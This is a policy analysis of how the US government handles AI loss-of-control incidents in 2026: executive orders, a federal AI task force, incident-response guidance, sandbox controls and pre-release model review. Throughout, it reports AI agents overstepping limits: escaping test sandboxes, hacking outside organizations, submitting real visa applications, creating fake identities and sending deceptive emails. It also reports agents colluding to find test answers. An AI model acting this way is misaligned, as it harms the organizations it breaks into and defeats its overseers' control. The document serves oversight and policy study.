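Outsiders can't easily tell whether agencies met most of these deadlines, because Trump did not require them to publish what they had done. He also worded the first two tasks so loosely, asking for "appropriate and expeditious action", that almost anything the responsible officials did would comply. The clearinghouse is easier to check. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) dates its launch to July 14, 12 days after the deadline.

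Gold Eagle, the administration's clearinghouse for software flaws, collects reports from government and industry, helps decide which flaws are most urgent, and coordinates repairs. Without coordination, several organizations may spend time on the same flaw while nobody looks at a worse one. But Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. When it launched, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programs. Data protection is a serious concern because a list of unrepaired flaws is very valuable to an attacker.

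Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, but saw some value in helping organizations decide what to fix first. If the rush to install fixes did cause the November outages, Gold Eagle had not solved that problem in its first four months. But four months is a short time for a new program, and many companies may not have been working with it.

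Section 4 directs the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. This expressly includes people who use AI agents to access data illegally. Because the section is aimed at misuse, it would not easily apply to the Hugging Face case, where no human told the agents to attack.

Better defenses, by contrast, help against both rogue agents and human criminals, since both need a flaw to get in. The OpenAI agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal used a flaw the agency hadn't known about. Section 2 may therefore help against loss of control, even though it contains nothing about detecting or shutting down an escaped model.

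### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced an AI task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4, 2026. It is meant to coordinate federal work on AI and the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. Its other leaders are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management.

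The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers the group would have. Since he could not give it new legal powers, its influence depends on its access to him and on the offices its members already hold. Ferguson's commission, for instance, can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. None of the four leaders comes from Commerce, which houses CAISI, or from Homeland Security, which houses CISA.

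The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the members also asked the president's council of science advisers to study three kinds of risk, including "model control and accountability". Including that category gives loss of control a more central place in federal policy than either of the June directives did.

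The leaders had already warned the companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first case before them was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Yet the October meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. Michael's job is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of break-ins and other problems.

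He reported progress on national standards for such reports when the group met again on November 12, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). The members also discussed how to get operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to report attacks without fear of legal trouble. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some legal protection when they monitor their networks and exchange information about threats, but it was due to expire in December 2026. If Congress lets it lapse, the task force will be asking companies to share more information with less legal protection.

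### Why CISA's absence matters

CISA normally deals with those operators, so its absence from the task force surprised cybersecurity specialists. In *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, Geller (2026) noted the absence the day after Trump's announcement, and CISA was still missing from public discussion of the group a month later. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reports that experts said the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA. If an AI agent were spreading through hospital networks, for example, somebody would have to reach thousands of hospitals quickly and be believed. CISA has spent years building the contacts for that, while the DNI's office mainly works with spy agencies.

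CISA had lost influence before October. Two sources told Axios that it played a secondary role in the response to Mythos, and an industry source said companies found it harder to know who to give threat information to (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). CISA still has formal duties under Executive Order 14409, including a role in the clearinghouse and in the classified tests of models.

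Whether it has the people to perform them is less clear. More than a thousand employees have left, Cybersecurity Dive reports, including many key experts in areas such as AI security. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that is critical of the administration, puts the loss at a third of the staff, which implies that CISA had a little over 3,000 people before. It adds that the White House wants to cut the budget by a further $700 million. CISA has also scaled back its help to infrastructure operators, according to McKay (2026), in *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*

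Andersen, now the acting director, insisted in June that CISA was ready to take a leading role in carrying out the order. By November the agency was hiring again. Sabin (2026), in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*, reports that about 400 candidates were in hiring or security clearance and that CISA planned to recruit at least 600 more. If all of them join, the agency will have replaced roughly as many people as it lost. The new staff will need time to get to know the operators and companies their predecessors dealt with.

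CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office. His nominee, Michael LoSapio, the top security executive at the software company Palantir, faces opposition from senators of both parties. LoSapio avoided questions about the agency's budget, staffing and priorities at his hearing on November 19 (Geller, 2026, *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*). A CISA spokesperson told Sabin that LoSapio has the technical expertise and experience for the job.

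The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, left in the same month. His office had only a few dozen people and had lost some of its AI staff. Clayton is filling in until the Senate confirms a successor, so he now leads the intelligence agencies, the AI task force and the coordination of civilian cyber policy. The administration argues that the jobs overlap, and having one person do them could speed up a decision in a crisis. But he would also have to run the intelligence agencies during that crisis. A former senior official criticized the turnover, telling Sabin that "we have no cyber leadership team in place".

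### Working with companies instead of regulating them

The administration thinks the government can get what it needs from companies by cooperating with them. In Executive Order 14409, the White House credits America's lead in AI to the talent of its industry and to the government's refusal to hold it back with "overly burdensome regulation". Trump fears that strict rules would give China the advantage. There is also a practical argument for cooperation, which Biden's staff accepted. NSM-25 notes that much of the expertise and computing power for AI is in private hands, and it made testing depend on the companies' cooperation. Officials who urgently need a developer's engineers will find it easier to get them if the government and the company aren't in court.

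Critics reply that companies have chosen for themselves when to cooperate, as the late disclosures of 2026 showed. The task force's warning about late notification suggests that its leaders share some of the critics' frustration. But the warning will work only if companies expect consequences, and the task force has not said what those would be.

The critics' point about staff is more damaging to the administration, because it applies even if one prefers cooperation. A voluntary arrangement needs officials whom companies trust and who understand technical reports and respond when companies call. The administration let many such people go from CISA while making its policy more dependent on them. One former CISA official told Sabin that the November appointments suggest the administration will in some ways "cede the narrative back to the companies". Regulation would not remove this problem,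 because enforcing a law also requires qualified people.

Clayton may try something between the two approaches. In September, six leading developers joined the White House accord, which calls for stronger internal controls and reviews of models. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. Clayton knows this model from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term. American stockbrokers have such a body, which can fine them or expel them from the business. It has that power because federal law requires most brokers to join and lets the commission overrule its decisions. Without a similar law, an AI company that disliked a ruling could leave the body.

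## Is there a plan for responding to an AI loss of control?

The US government has not published a plan for what officials should do when an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot stop it. A classified plan may exist. The public documents cover only parts of the problem. Guidance from October 2026 advises AI companies on handling incidents with rogue agents, and an older system for responding to cyberattacks assigns roles to the FBI, CISA and the intelligence agencies. Officials would probably fall back on the cyberattack system.

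### Ten practices for AI companies

NIST, NSA and CISA published the guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), on October 16, the day after the White House's AI task force held its first official meeting. CAISI wrote NIST's share under its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that by then Google had joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in disclosing that its models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations. Many of the companies' researchers thought that hundreds or thousands of similar escapes might have happened over the summer.

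The practices follow the order in which a company would deal with an incident.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design technical controls and put them in place. 2. Get the organization and its staff ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check that the monitors work, and secure them. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyze evidence. 6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity. |
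| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

All ten are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but said organizations using such agents might apply them too. Four days later, NSA (2026) urged every organization that uses AI to adopt them, especially those that defend military networks and the Pentagon's contractors.

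The definition of a "control incident" may be the most useful part for officials. The agencies use the term when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits the operator set on its task or the operator's ability to oversee it. If a hacker tricks an agent with hidden instructions, or someone has sabotaged the model in advance, the agencies don't treat that as the primary cause of a control incident, because someone did instruct the agent. They also define a "near-miss", when there was a foreseeable risk of a control incident but none happened.

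Control incidents are a broader category than loss of control because they include cases where the operator can still stop the agent. This makes them a good basis for early warnings. In late May, when OpenAI's staff saw an agent on the internet, where it should not have been, the company could have recognized a control incident without first deciding whether it had lost control.

The NSA's press release makes this a little less clear. It describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, while the joint guidance includes actions that affect nobody outside the company. A developer that catches an agent breaking into the company's internal software, as OpenAI did on July 5, might reasonably conclude from the press release that it doesn't need to report the incident.

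There is also no common severity scale yet. The agencies tell each developer to set its own criteria and scores, and they list severity scores as an area for future work. Two companies could therefore rate the same escape differently, and a federal official who hears that an incident is "severe" would have to ask what the company means.

### Securing the test environment

The same document contains what Johnson calls the government's most detailed advice on securing sandboxes, most of it under the first practice. Developers should give an agent only the access its task requires and build a fresh environment for each use where possible. They should restrict network access to a short list of approved destinations and send any traffic through a gateway they monitor. The instructions to the agent should also state what it may not do.

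Several items correspond to what went wrong at OpenAI in July. For example, the agencies want developers to limit communication between agents to intended channels, and OpenAI's agents had found a way to discuss the test exercises with one another. The agencies also want developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit flaws in the software around them. To prepare for worse cases, they want developers to identify every way an agent could keep itself running or communicate without permission, and to pay particular attention to any channel that could be used to copy the model's weights or run the model unmonitored.

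The agencies recommend that developers test these controls with both people and AI systems before using them. They say AI should do this testing only where an agent that exceeds its instructions could not harm critical systems. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models in test environments, because there is too much data for researchers to read. The agencies also recommend independent outside auditors. Some critics think Anthropic and OpenAI already depend too heavily on a few small research organizations such as METR, and ask why the companies don't hire established cybersecurity firms.

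Better sandboxes would probably have prevented much of the trouble in 2026, but OpenAI's biggest mistake in July was restarting its tests after a repair that didn't hold. The seventh practice directly addresses that mistake. The agencies also want senior executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after staff have told them the risks. At OpenAI on June 27, on-call staff advised that a run did not need to stop. An executive might have made the same decision, but would have had to hear the case for stopping first.

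On May 1, CISA (2026) announced related advice, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which it published with the NSA and four allied cyber agencies. The advice is for organizations, such as banks or ministries, that use AI agents in their own work.

The October guidance gives victims less help. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argued that it leaves them "dangerously exposed". The guidance does tell developers to coordinate with affected parties and to open a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But it is not written mainly for victims such as Hugging Face and Services Australia, the agency whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent entered, or for the official who receives a developer's notice under the ninth practice. Any guidance on what that official should do next is in older documents.

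### What officials would use by default

Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama signed in July 2016, sets out how federal agencies respond to cyber incidents. No single agency commands the whole response. The Justice Department, acting through the FBI, leads in investigating the attack, identifying the attackers and disrupting them. Homeland Security, now through CISA, leads in helping victims protect their systems and finding others at risk. The Director of National Intelligence leads on intelligence support. A hacked private company remains responsible for its own recovery.

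Most incidents go no further than that. An incident counts as "significant" if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. The agencies can then form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which can include companies, to work from one plan. A separate group under the National Security Council handles policy. If power stations or hospitals failed, the Federal Emergency Management Agency would deal with the physical consequences under its own disaster plans.

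The FBI and the Director of National Intelligence divided the work this way when they ruled out an attack during the November 2026 outages.

More detailed documents sit below the directive.

| Document | Who uses it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential Policy Directive 41 (2016) | Federal agencies | No withdrawal publicly known |
| National Cyber Incident Response Plan (2016) | Federal agencies, states and companies | CISA published a draft update in December 2024 |
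| CISA's incident and vulnerability response playbooks (2021) | Civilian federal agencies | The 2025 AI Action Plan called for additions on AI |
| NIST's incident response guide, SP 800-61 (third revision, 2025) | Any organization's response team | NIST plans an update covering AI |
| Key Practices (October 2026) | AI developers | Version 1.0, voluntary |

CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) is a draft for public comment that "does not represent the final position of the U.S. Government". The 2016 plan applies until CISA issues a final version, and it predates any AI agent that could break into a company. The playbooks are more practical, and explain how an agency's security team should prepare for, detect, contain and remove an intruder, and then recover.

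### Where an AI incident fits badly

The cyber response system is designed for attacks on computers. In a footnote, NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish cybersecurity incidents, which target a system or its information, from control incidents, which originate in the AI system. One event can be both. But an agent might move machinery, make payments or contact outsiders without permission, and none of these has to involve hacking.

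*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case like this at Anthropic in 2026. A model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. None were processed, and the department said its systems were never compromised. The FBI would have no intruder to look for and CISA no damaged system to repair, even though the model had carried out a test task on a real government website without being told to.

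Federal law might still cover the case from the department's side. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* use a statutory definition of "incident" that includes violations of law, security policies and acceptable use policies, and civilian agencies must notify and consult CISA about incidents involving their own systems. If the false applications broke the website's terms of use, the State Department could have treated them as an incident. But the duty to notify CISA would fall on the department, which may not know that an AI agent was responsible. A separate rule would require many critical infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents to CISA, but it was still waiting for White House review on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

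The bigger difficulty is that the 2016 directive has no role for a developer that wants to help stop an attack by its own agents. In an ordinary attack, only the victim cooperates. But when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, only OpenAI could switch them off, and it wanted to help once it understood what had happened. Under the directive, the FBI would investigate the break-in and CISA would help Hugging Face, but nobody has the specific job of going to the developer and checking that every copy of the model has stopped. OpenAI did that itself in July, and it took ten days. CAISI would be the natural choice for this job because its staff test these models, but it did not exist in 2016. Officials could bring both CAISI and the developer into a coordination group, but they would have to think of doing so during the emergency.

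The directive also tells agencies to generally let victims decide whether to inform the public and other affected companies. This protects a hacked business from having the government announce the hack. It works less well if an AI agent has copied itself onto computers at many organizations, because they all need to know quickly and the first victim may prefer to stay quiet.

The threshold for a significant incident raises a similar problem because it depends on likely harm, and the known harm from the 2026 escapes was mostly small. An official could argue that a rogue agent with access to many networks is likely to do serious damage even if it has done none yet. But without an agreed list of warning signs, the official would have to persuade several agencies, possibly overnight.

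One can fairly reply that agents get into computers through the same flaws as human hackers, and that people who have handled previous attacks will do better than people reading a new plan for the first time. CISA's recent alert on AI attack tools gives this view some support. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports CISA's November 30 statement that such tools let attackers hit more organizations faster but do not change their techniques or the flaws they target. The FBI released a six-step program a day later for strengthening defenses and speeding up reports of intrusions. Both the alert and the program concern human attackers who use AI. If an agent went rogue, the existing system would handle the victims' side reasonably well, and most of what is missing concerns the developer. An annex to the present plan might be enough to fill that gap.

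### What NIST is changing

NIST has begun some of this work. On May 14, 2026, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, it held a workshop on AI incidents that drew more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. In its slides, NIST asked them whether existing guidance is sufficient and whether AI incidents differ from other incidents. The slides listed "reward hacking", in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended, as a possible malfunction. OpenAI's agents were attempting something like this when they looked for test answers.

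NIST's incident response guide was already in its third revision. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, pointed out that AI can play several parts in an incident, such as being the victim or deceiving people on behalf of an attacker or a defender. NIST and CAISI planned to begin with two projects, one on attacks against AI systems and one on misuse and malfunction.

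In November NIST published its findings from the workshop. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists remaining work that includes updating the guide, exploring new resources for model developers, and clarifying how responsibility is divided among developers, deployers and users. NIST therefore still listed that basic question as unresolved ten months into a year of escapes. But the October guidance had already covered part of the developers' share, and the three agencies issued it only three months after the Hugging Face break-in, which is quick for joint guidance.

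### What outside researchers recommended

Researchers outside government had described most of these gaps before 2026. Wasil and colleagues listed the ways the government could detect, prevent or respond to each of their three scenarios, and looked for what was missing.

Their scenarios rest on five assumptions, including that AI could greatly speed up AI research and that developers may be unable to control their agents' goals. They accept that some of the threats would be considerably less likely if all five assumptions were false. Because this was a desk study, it can show that a hotline or a plan doesn't exist, but not how officials would behave under pressure. It also found that the National Preparedness Report, a federal review of the country's readiness for disasters, did not cover AI risks, which doesn't depend on the scenarios.

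In a 2025 RAND study of AI loss of control, Somani and colleagues examined detection, escalation and containment. They found no consensus on which AI abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs matter most. They wrote that firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough. They recommended a shared definition of loss of control, regular exercises at AI companies, and protected channels for employees to raise an alarm. They also advised governments to consider requiring incident reports.

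CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025) measured the administration's AI Action Plan against three abilities a government needs: knowing what is happening, changing policy quickly, and responding to incidents. To persuade an administration that dislikes regulation, CNAS argued that preparation protects innovation, because a disaster could turn the public against AI as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did with nuclear power. It supported the voluntary approach for now, but expected companies to share less as openness became more expensive, and wanted officials to have a plan for mandatory sharing ready in case that happened.

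The table compares the main recommendations with what the government is publicly known to have done by early December 2026.

| Recommendation | Made by | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a definition and criteria for detection | Somani and colleagues | Partly done. The October guidance defines control incidents but leaves criteria to developers |
| Write plans for specific AI emergencies, with triggers | Wasil and colleagues; CNAS | No public plan |
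| Create an AI emergency unit | Wasil and colleagues | The task force coordinates policy, but no response unit is publicly known |
| Staff a hotline with AI specialists | Wasil and colleagues | None publicly known. The task force is designing a process for incident reports |
| Place government auditors inside AI companies | Wasil and colleagues | Not done. The guidance recommends independent auditors instead |
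| Protect model weights | Wasil and colleagues; Somani and colleagues | Voluntary partnerships ordered in June 2026 |
| Make CAISI the lead agency for AI risks | CNAS | Not done. CAISI's parent department has no seat among the task force's leaders |
| Update CISA's playbooks with AI companies' help | CNAS | No finished update publicly known. NIST consulted industry on its own guide |
| Hold regular exercises | All three | CISA held AI exercises in 2024. The guidance tells developers to run drills |
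| Review incidents afterwards and learn from them | CNAS | No standing federal review publicly known |

The government has mostly turned the recommendations it has acted on into advice for companies. It has moved much more slowly on those that would give a federal office a new duty. That is partly because CNAS made its recommendations only a year ago. But Wasil and colleagues asked for a hotline in 2024, and it would have been one of the cheapest items on their list.

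### What the exercises have tested

CISA held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI in June 2024, at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an imaginary emergency and decide what they would do at each stage. According to SecurityWeek, more than 50 AI experts from agencies and companies took part. They looked for chances to share information, assessed their own procedures, and identified what to improve.

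CISA chose incidents that threaten an AI system, other systems that the AI enables or creates, or information stored on any of these. That description covers a hacked chatbot at a bank, but not an agent that leaves its sandbox and breaks into an unrelated company, because the company's servers have nothing to do with the AI. A second exercise, held in San Francisco that September, dealt with an attack on an AI system in the financial industry. CISA used the lessons from both exercises in a voluntary playbook on sharing information about AI security, which it published in January 2025, six days before Trump took office.

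In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investment firm that works for the US intelligence agencies, offers a shorter, 60-minute exercise. In-Q-Tel defines an AI incident more broadly than CISA does, as any unexpected behavior by an AI system that harms or could harm people or property, which would include loss of control. But its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) is for individual organizations, few of which it considers prepared for AI failures, and the exercise does not rehearse a national response.

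RAND's Principals Committee exercises more closely resemble a national crisis. They test judgment at the most senior level, but not whether a warning would reach that level. In 2026, the warnings often stalled at much lower levels.

No federal agency is publicly known to have held an exercise on loss of control. Under the October guidance, developers should run drills for control incidents, including how they would report them, and officials could ask to join. An agency could also start with a test that involves no company. It could send its own security inbox a message like the one OpenAI sent Services Australia at 2:42 a.m., and time how long the message takes to reach someone who knows to call the developer.

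## How does the government get to examine a model before release?

No federal statute requires an AI developer to show the government a model before releasing it, so officials depend on the developer's consent. Some companies have signed testing agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, developers can also submit models for a separate review of the models' hacking ability. In September, six companies promised the president they would bring in outside auditors. These arrangements are all formally voluntary, but critics doubt that a company could refuse in practice.

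### CAISI's testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, evaluate their models before and after release. On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined them, and that it had renegotiated the two original agreements to fit Trump's AI Action Plan. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models (Tillipman, 2026, *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*). In March, CAISI had also agreed to help evaluate models for USAi, a platform where federal agencies try out and adopt AI.

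Because of these tests, the government has engineers who already know how a model behaves, which would be valuable in an emergency. But CAISI cannot delay a release if it dislikes what it finds. Outsiders also learn little from its work. A week after Trump signed the June order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect, though the testing continued.

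### The steps in section 3

In section 3 of the order, Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to design the new review. They had to consult several other offices, including NIST, which houses CAISI. The White House's text sets out these steps.

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, or set of tests, for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
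2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still working on meets that threshold. The NSA director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property protect the company during this time.
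4. The developer and the government work together to choose the trusted partners.

The partners get the model early so that they can defend themselves. For example, a software company or a power utility could use it to find and fix flaws in its own systems before attackers have an equally good tool.

The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. Trump set no limit on how long the partners may have it to themselves, and he gave the government no part in deciding when to release it to the public.

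Tillipman points out that nothing in the order requires the NSA director to wait for a developer's request before making a designation. She compares the designation to a risk label, and the order itself attaches no restriction to it. Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its model scored. The company also cannot use the order to challenge the result in court.

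Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This clause was disputed before Trump signed the order. The White House had invited technology executives to the Oval Office to watch him sign an earlier draft, which allowed 90 days of access. It canceled the ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, and other technology leaders. Their loudest public objection was that the order would slow American companies in the race with China. Tillipman thinks a narrower worry, that voluntary review could become a licensing system, was more important legally. Twelve days after the cancellation, Trump signed a version that cut access to 30 days and kept the disclaimer.

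### Why a hacking test is not a test for loss of control

The benchmark measures how well a model can hack, not whether it would hack without permission, deceive its overseers or resist a shutdown. A deceptive model with ordinary hacking skills would therefore fall below the threshold, and a skilled model that obeyed every instruction could exceed it. The benchmark can still help officials find the models most able to escape, since escaping can require hacking, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

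The review's timing also limits it. Section 3 counts its 30 days back from a planned release, so OpenAI could have followed every step without showing officials the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face hacking.

Governments can test for this kind of behavior, but the tests carry risks. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviors and were not separate incidents.

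The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. Its researchers still don't fully understand why the models moved on to real targets, and it is now building network controls and live monitoring to catch such behavior earlier. An American agency that ran similar tests would need the same precautions, or its safety review could cause an incident.

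### GPT-5.6's limited release

Officials tried out part of this process on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before they had finished designing the process. OpenAI showed the government its plans for the model and what the model could do. On June 26, it released the model only to a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release. Altman called the limited release "bad news" because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day.

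Twelve days later, on July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light for a broad launch". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says this made government approval of public releases a formal practice. "Formal" is too strong, because OpenAI had agreed to a request and no rule required the approval. But officials went further than section 3, which covers early access and the choice of partners, not the public release date.

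Such a review may also reveal little about whether a model will stay under control. The Hugging Face break-in, in which GPT-5.6 Sol had a minor part, began three days after the model's reported approval. This does not prove that officials misjudged the product, since the tests ran without some of its usual safeguards.

### What is known of the finished framework

The administration presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on August 4 but decided not to publish it. Outsiders know about it from people familiar with the discussions and from press reports, which Nolan brings together.

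According to these accounts, the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Several officials from across the administration would carry out the review, with no single agency in charge. Officials want companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible.

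Testing a nearly finished model makes sense because an early version may behave differently from the one customers will use. But by then the company may have been using the model internally for months.

One reported provision would affect internal deployment. During the review, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limit employees' access to it. If this account is right, a developer would have to restrict its own use of a powerful model for up to 30 days. The restriction would still begin late, and it would apply only to models the company had chosen to submit.

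Models with open weights, which anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework. That excludes the Chinese models that most worry US officials, although a Chinese developer would be unlikely to give its model to the NSA. American developers of open models have mixed feelings about the exclusion. It spares them a review, but customers may prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Some developers don't know whether they could submit an open model if they wanted to.

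The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question is important for safety because a ban on sharing might force companies to keep new models from Britain's institute, which has already caught two American models attacking real targets.

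### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a short document called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it, as did Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. Trump published the text on Truth Social.

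*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarizes the four layers of controls that companies should set up for frontier models.

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, during training and use. They cover hacking as well as biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work, and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
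3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors. It has to make sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to keep their models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. By then Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. The signatories will meet regularly to work out common safety standards. They accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

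The Joint Commitment addresses loss of control more directly than the June order does, because it covers a model's behavior and starts during training. Parts of it also fit what went wrong at OpenAI. Nobody was running the monitoring on the hacking tests, and a team assigned to check the monitoring might have noticed. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The story came out during Altman's speech at a product event, according to Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A board committee that hears directly from auditors could learn of such warnings even if executives ignored them.

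It is much less clear what happens if a company breaks its promises. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The auditors' reports go to the company's board. In Mascellino's account, none of the four layers involves the government, so officials would have to learn of a serious finding some other way.

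The choice of auditor is another weak point. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules for auditors could bring her business. But her question is fair, because outside evaluators can make serious mistakes. For example, the testing company Irregular misconfigured a cybersecurity evaluation of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, and the model got onto the internet and broke into another company's systems.

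Companies may still face consequences under existing law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might sue a company that publicly claimed to follow the commitment while ignoring it, though Duball notes that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors. Private parties can also sue. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face break-in, and the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company.

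The participants disagreed about how much the document achieved. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called it a start, while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

| Arrangement | Who examines the model | When | What they look for | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | CAISI | Before and after release | Mainly demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons | The agreements' existence; officials reportedly halted reports on results in June 2026 |
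| Framework under Executive Order 14409 | Officials from several agencies; the NSA director designates covered models | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Cyber capability | The order, but not the framework, benchmark or threshold |
| Joint Commitment | The company and an outside auditor of its controls | During training and use | Capabilities, alignment, and cyber, biological and chemical risks | The commitment's text |

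### Is this licensing in practice?

Section 3 does not require developers to get a license before releasing a model. A developer that releases a powerful model without telling the government has not broken the order. Critics say this freedom means little in practice, because the government has many other ways to hurt a company that refuses to cooperate.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that Trump now effectively controls the standards for new models, early access to them and when they are released. Adam Conner wrote both this article and the later list of open questions. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, also objects, calling the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He expects it to be more burdensome than what President Biden set up.

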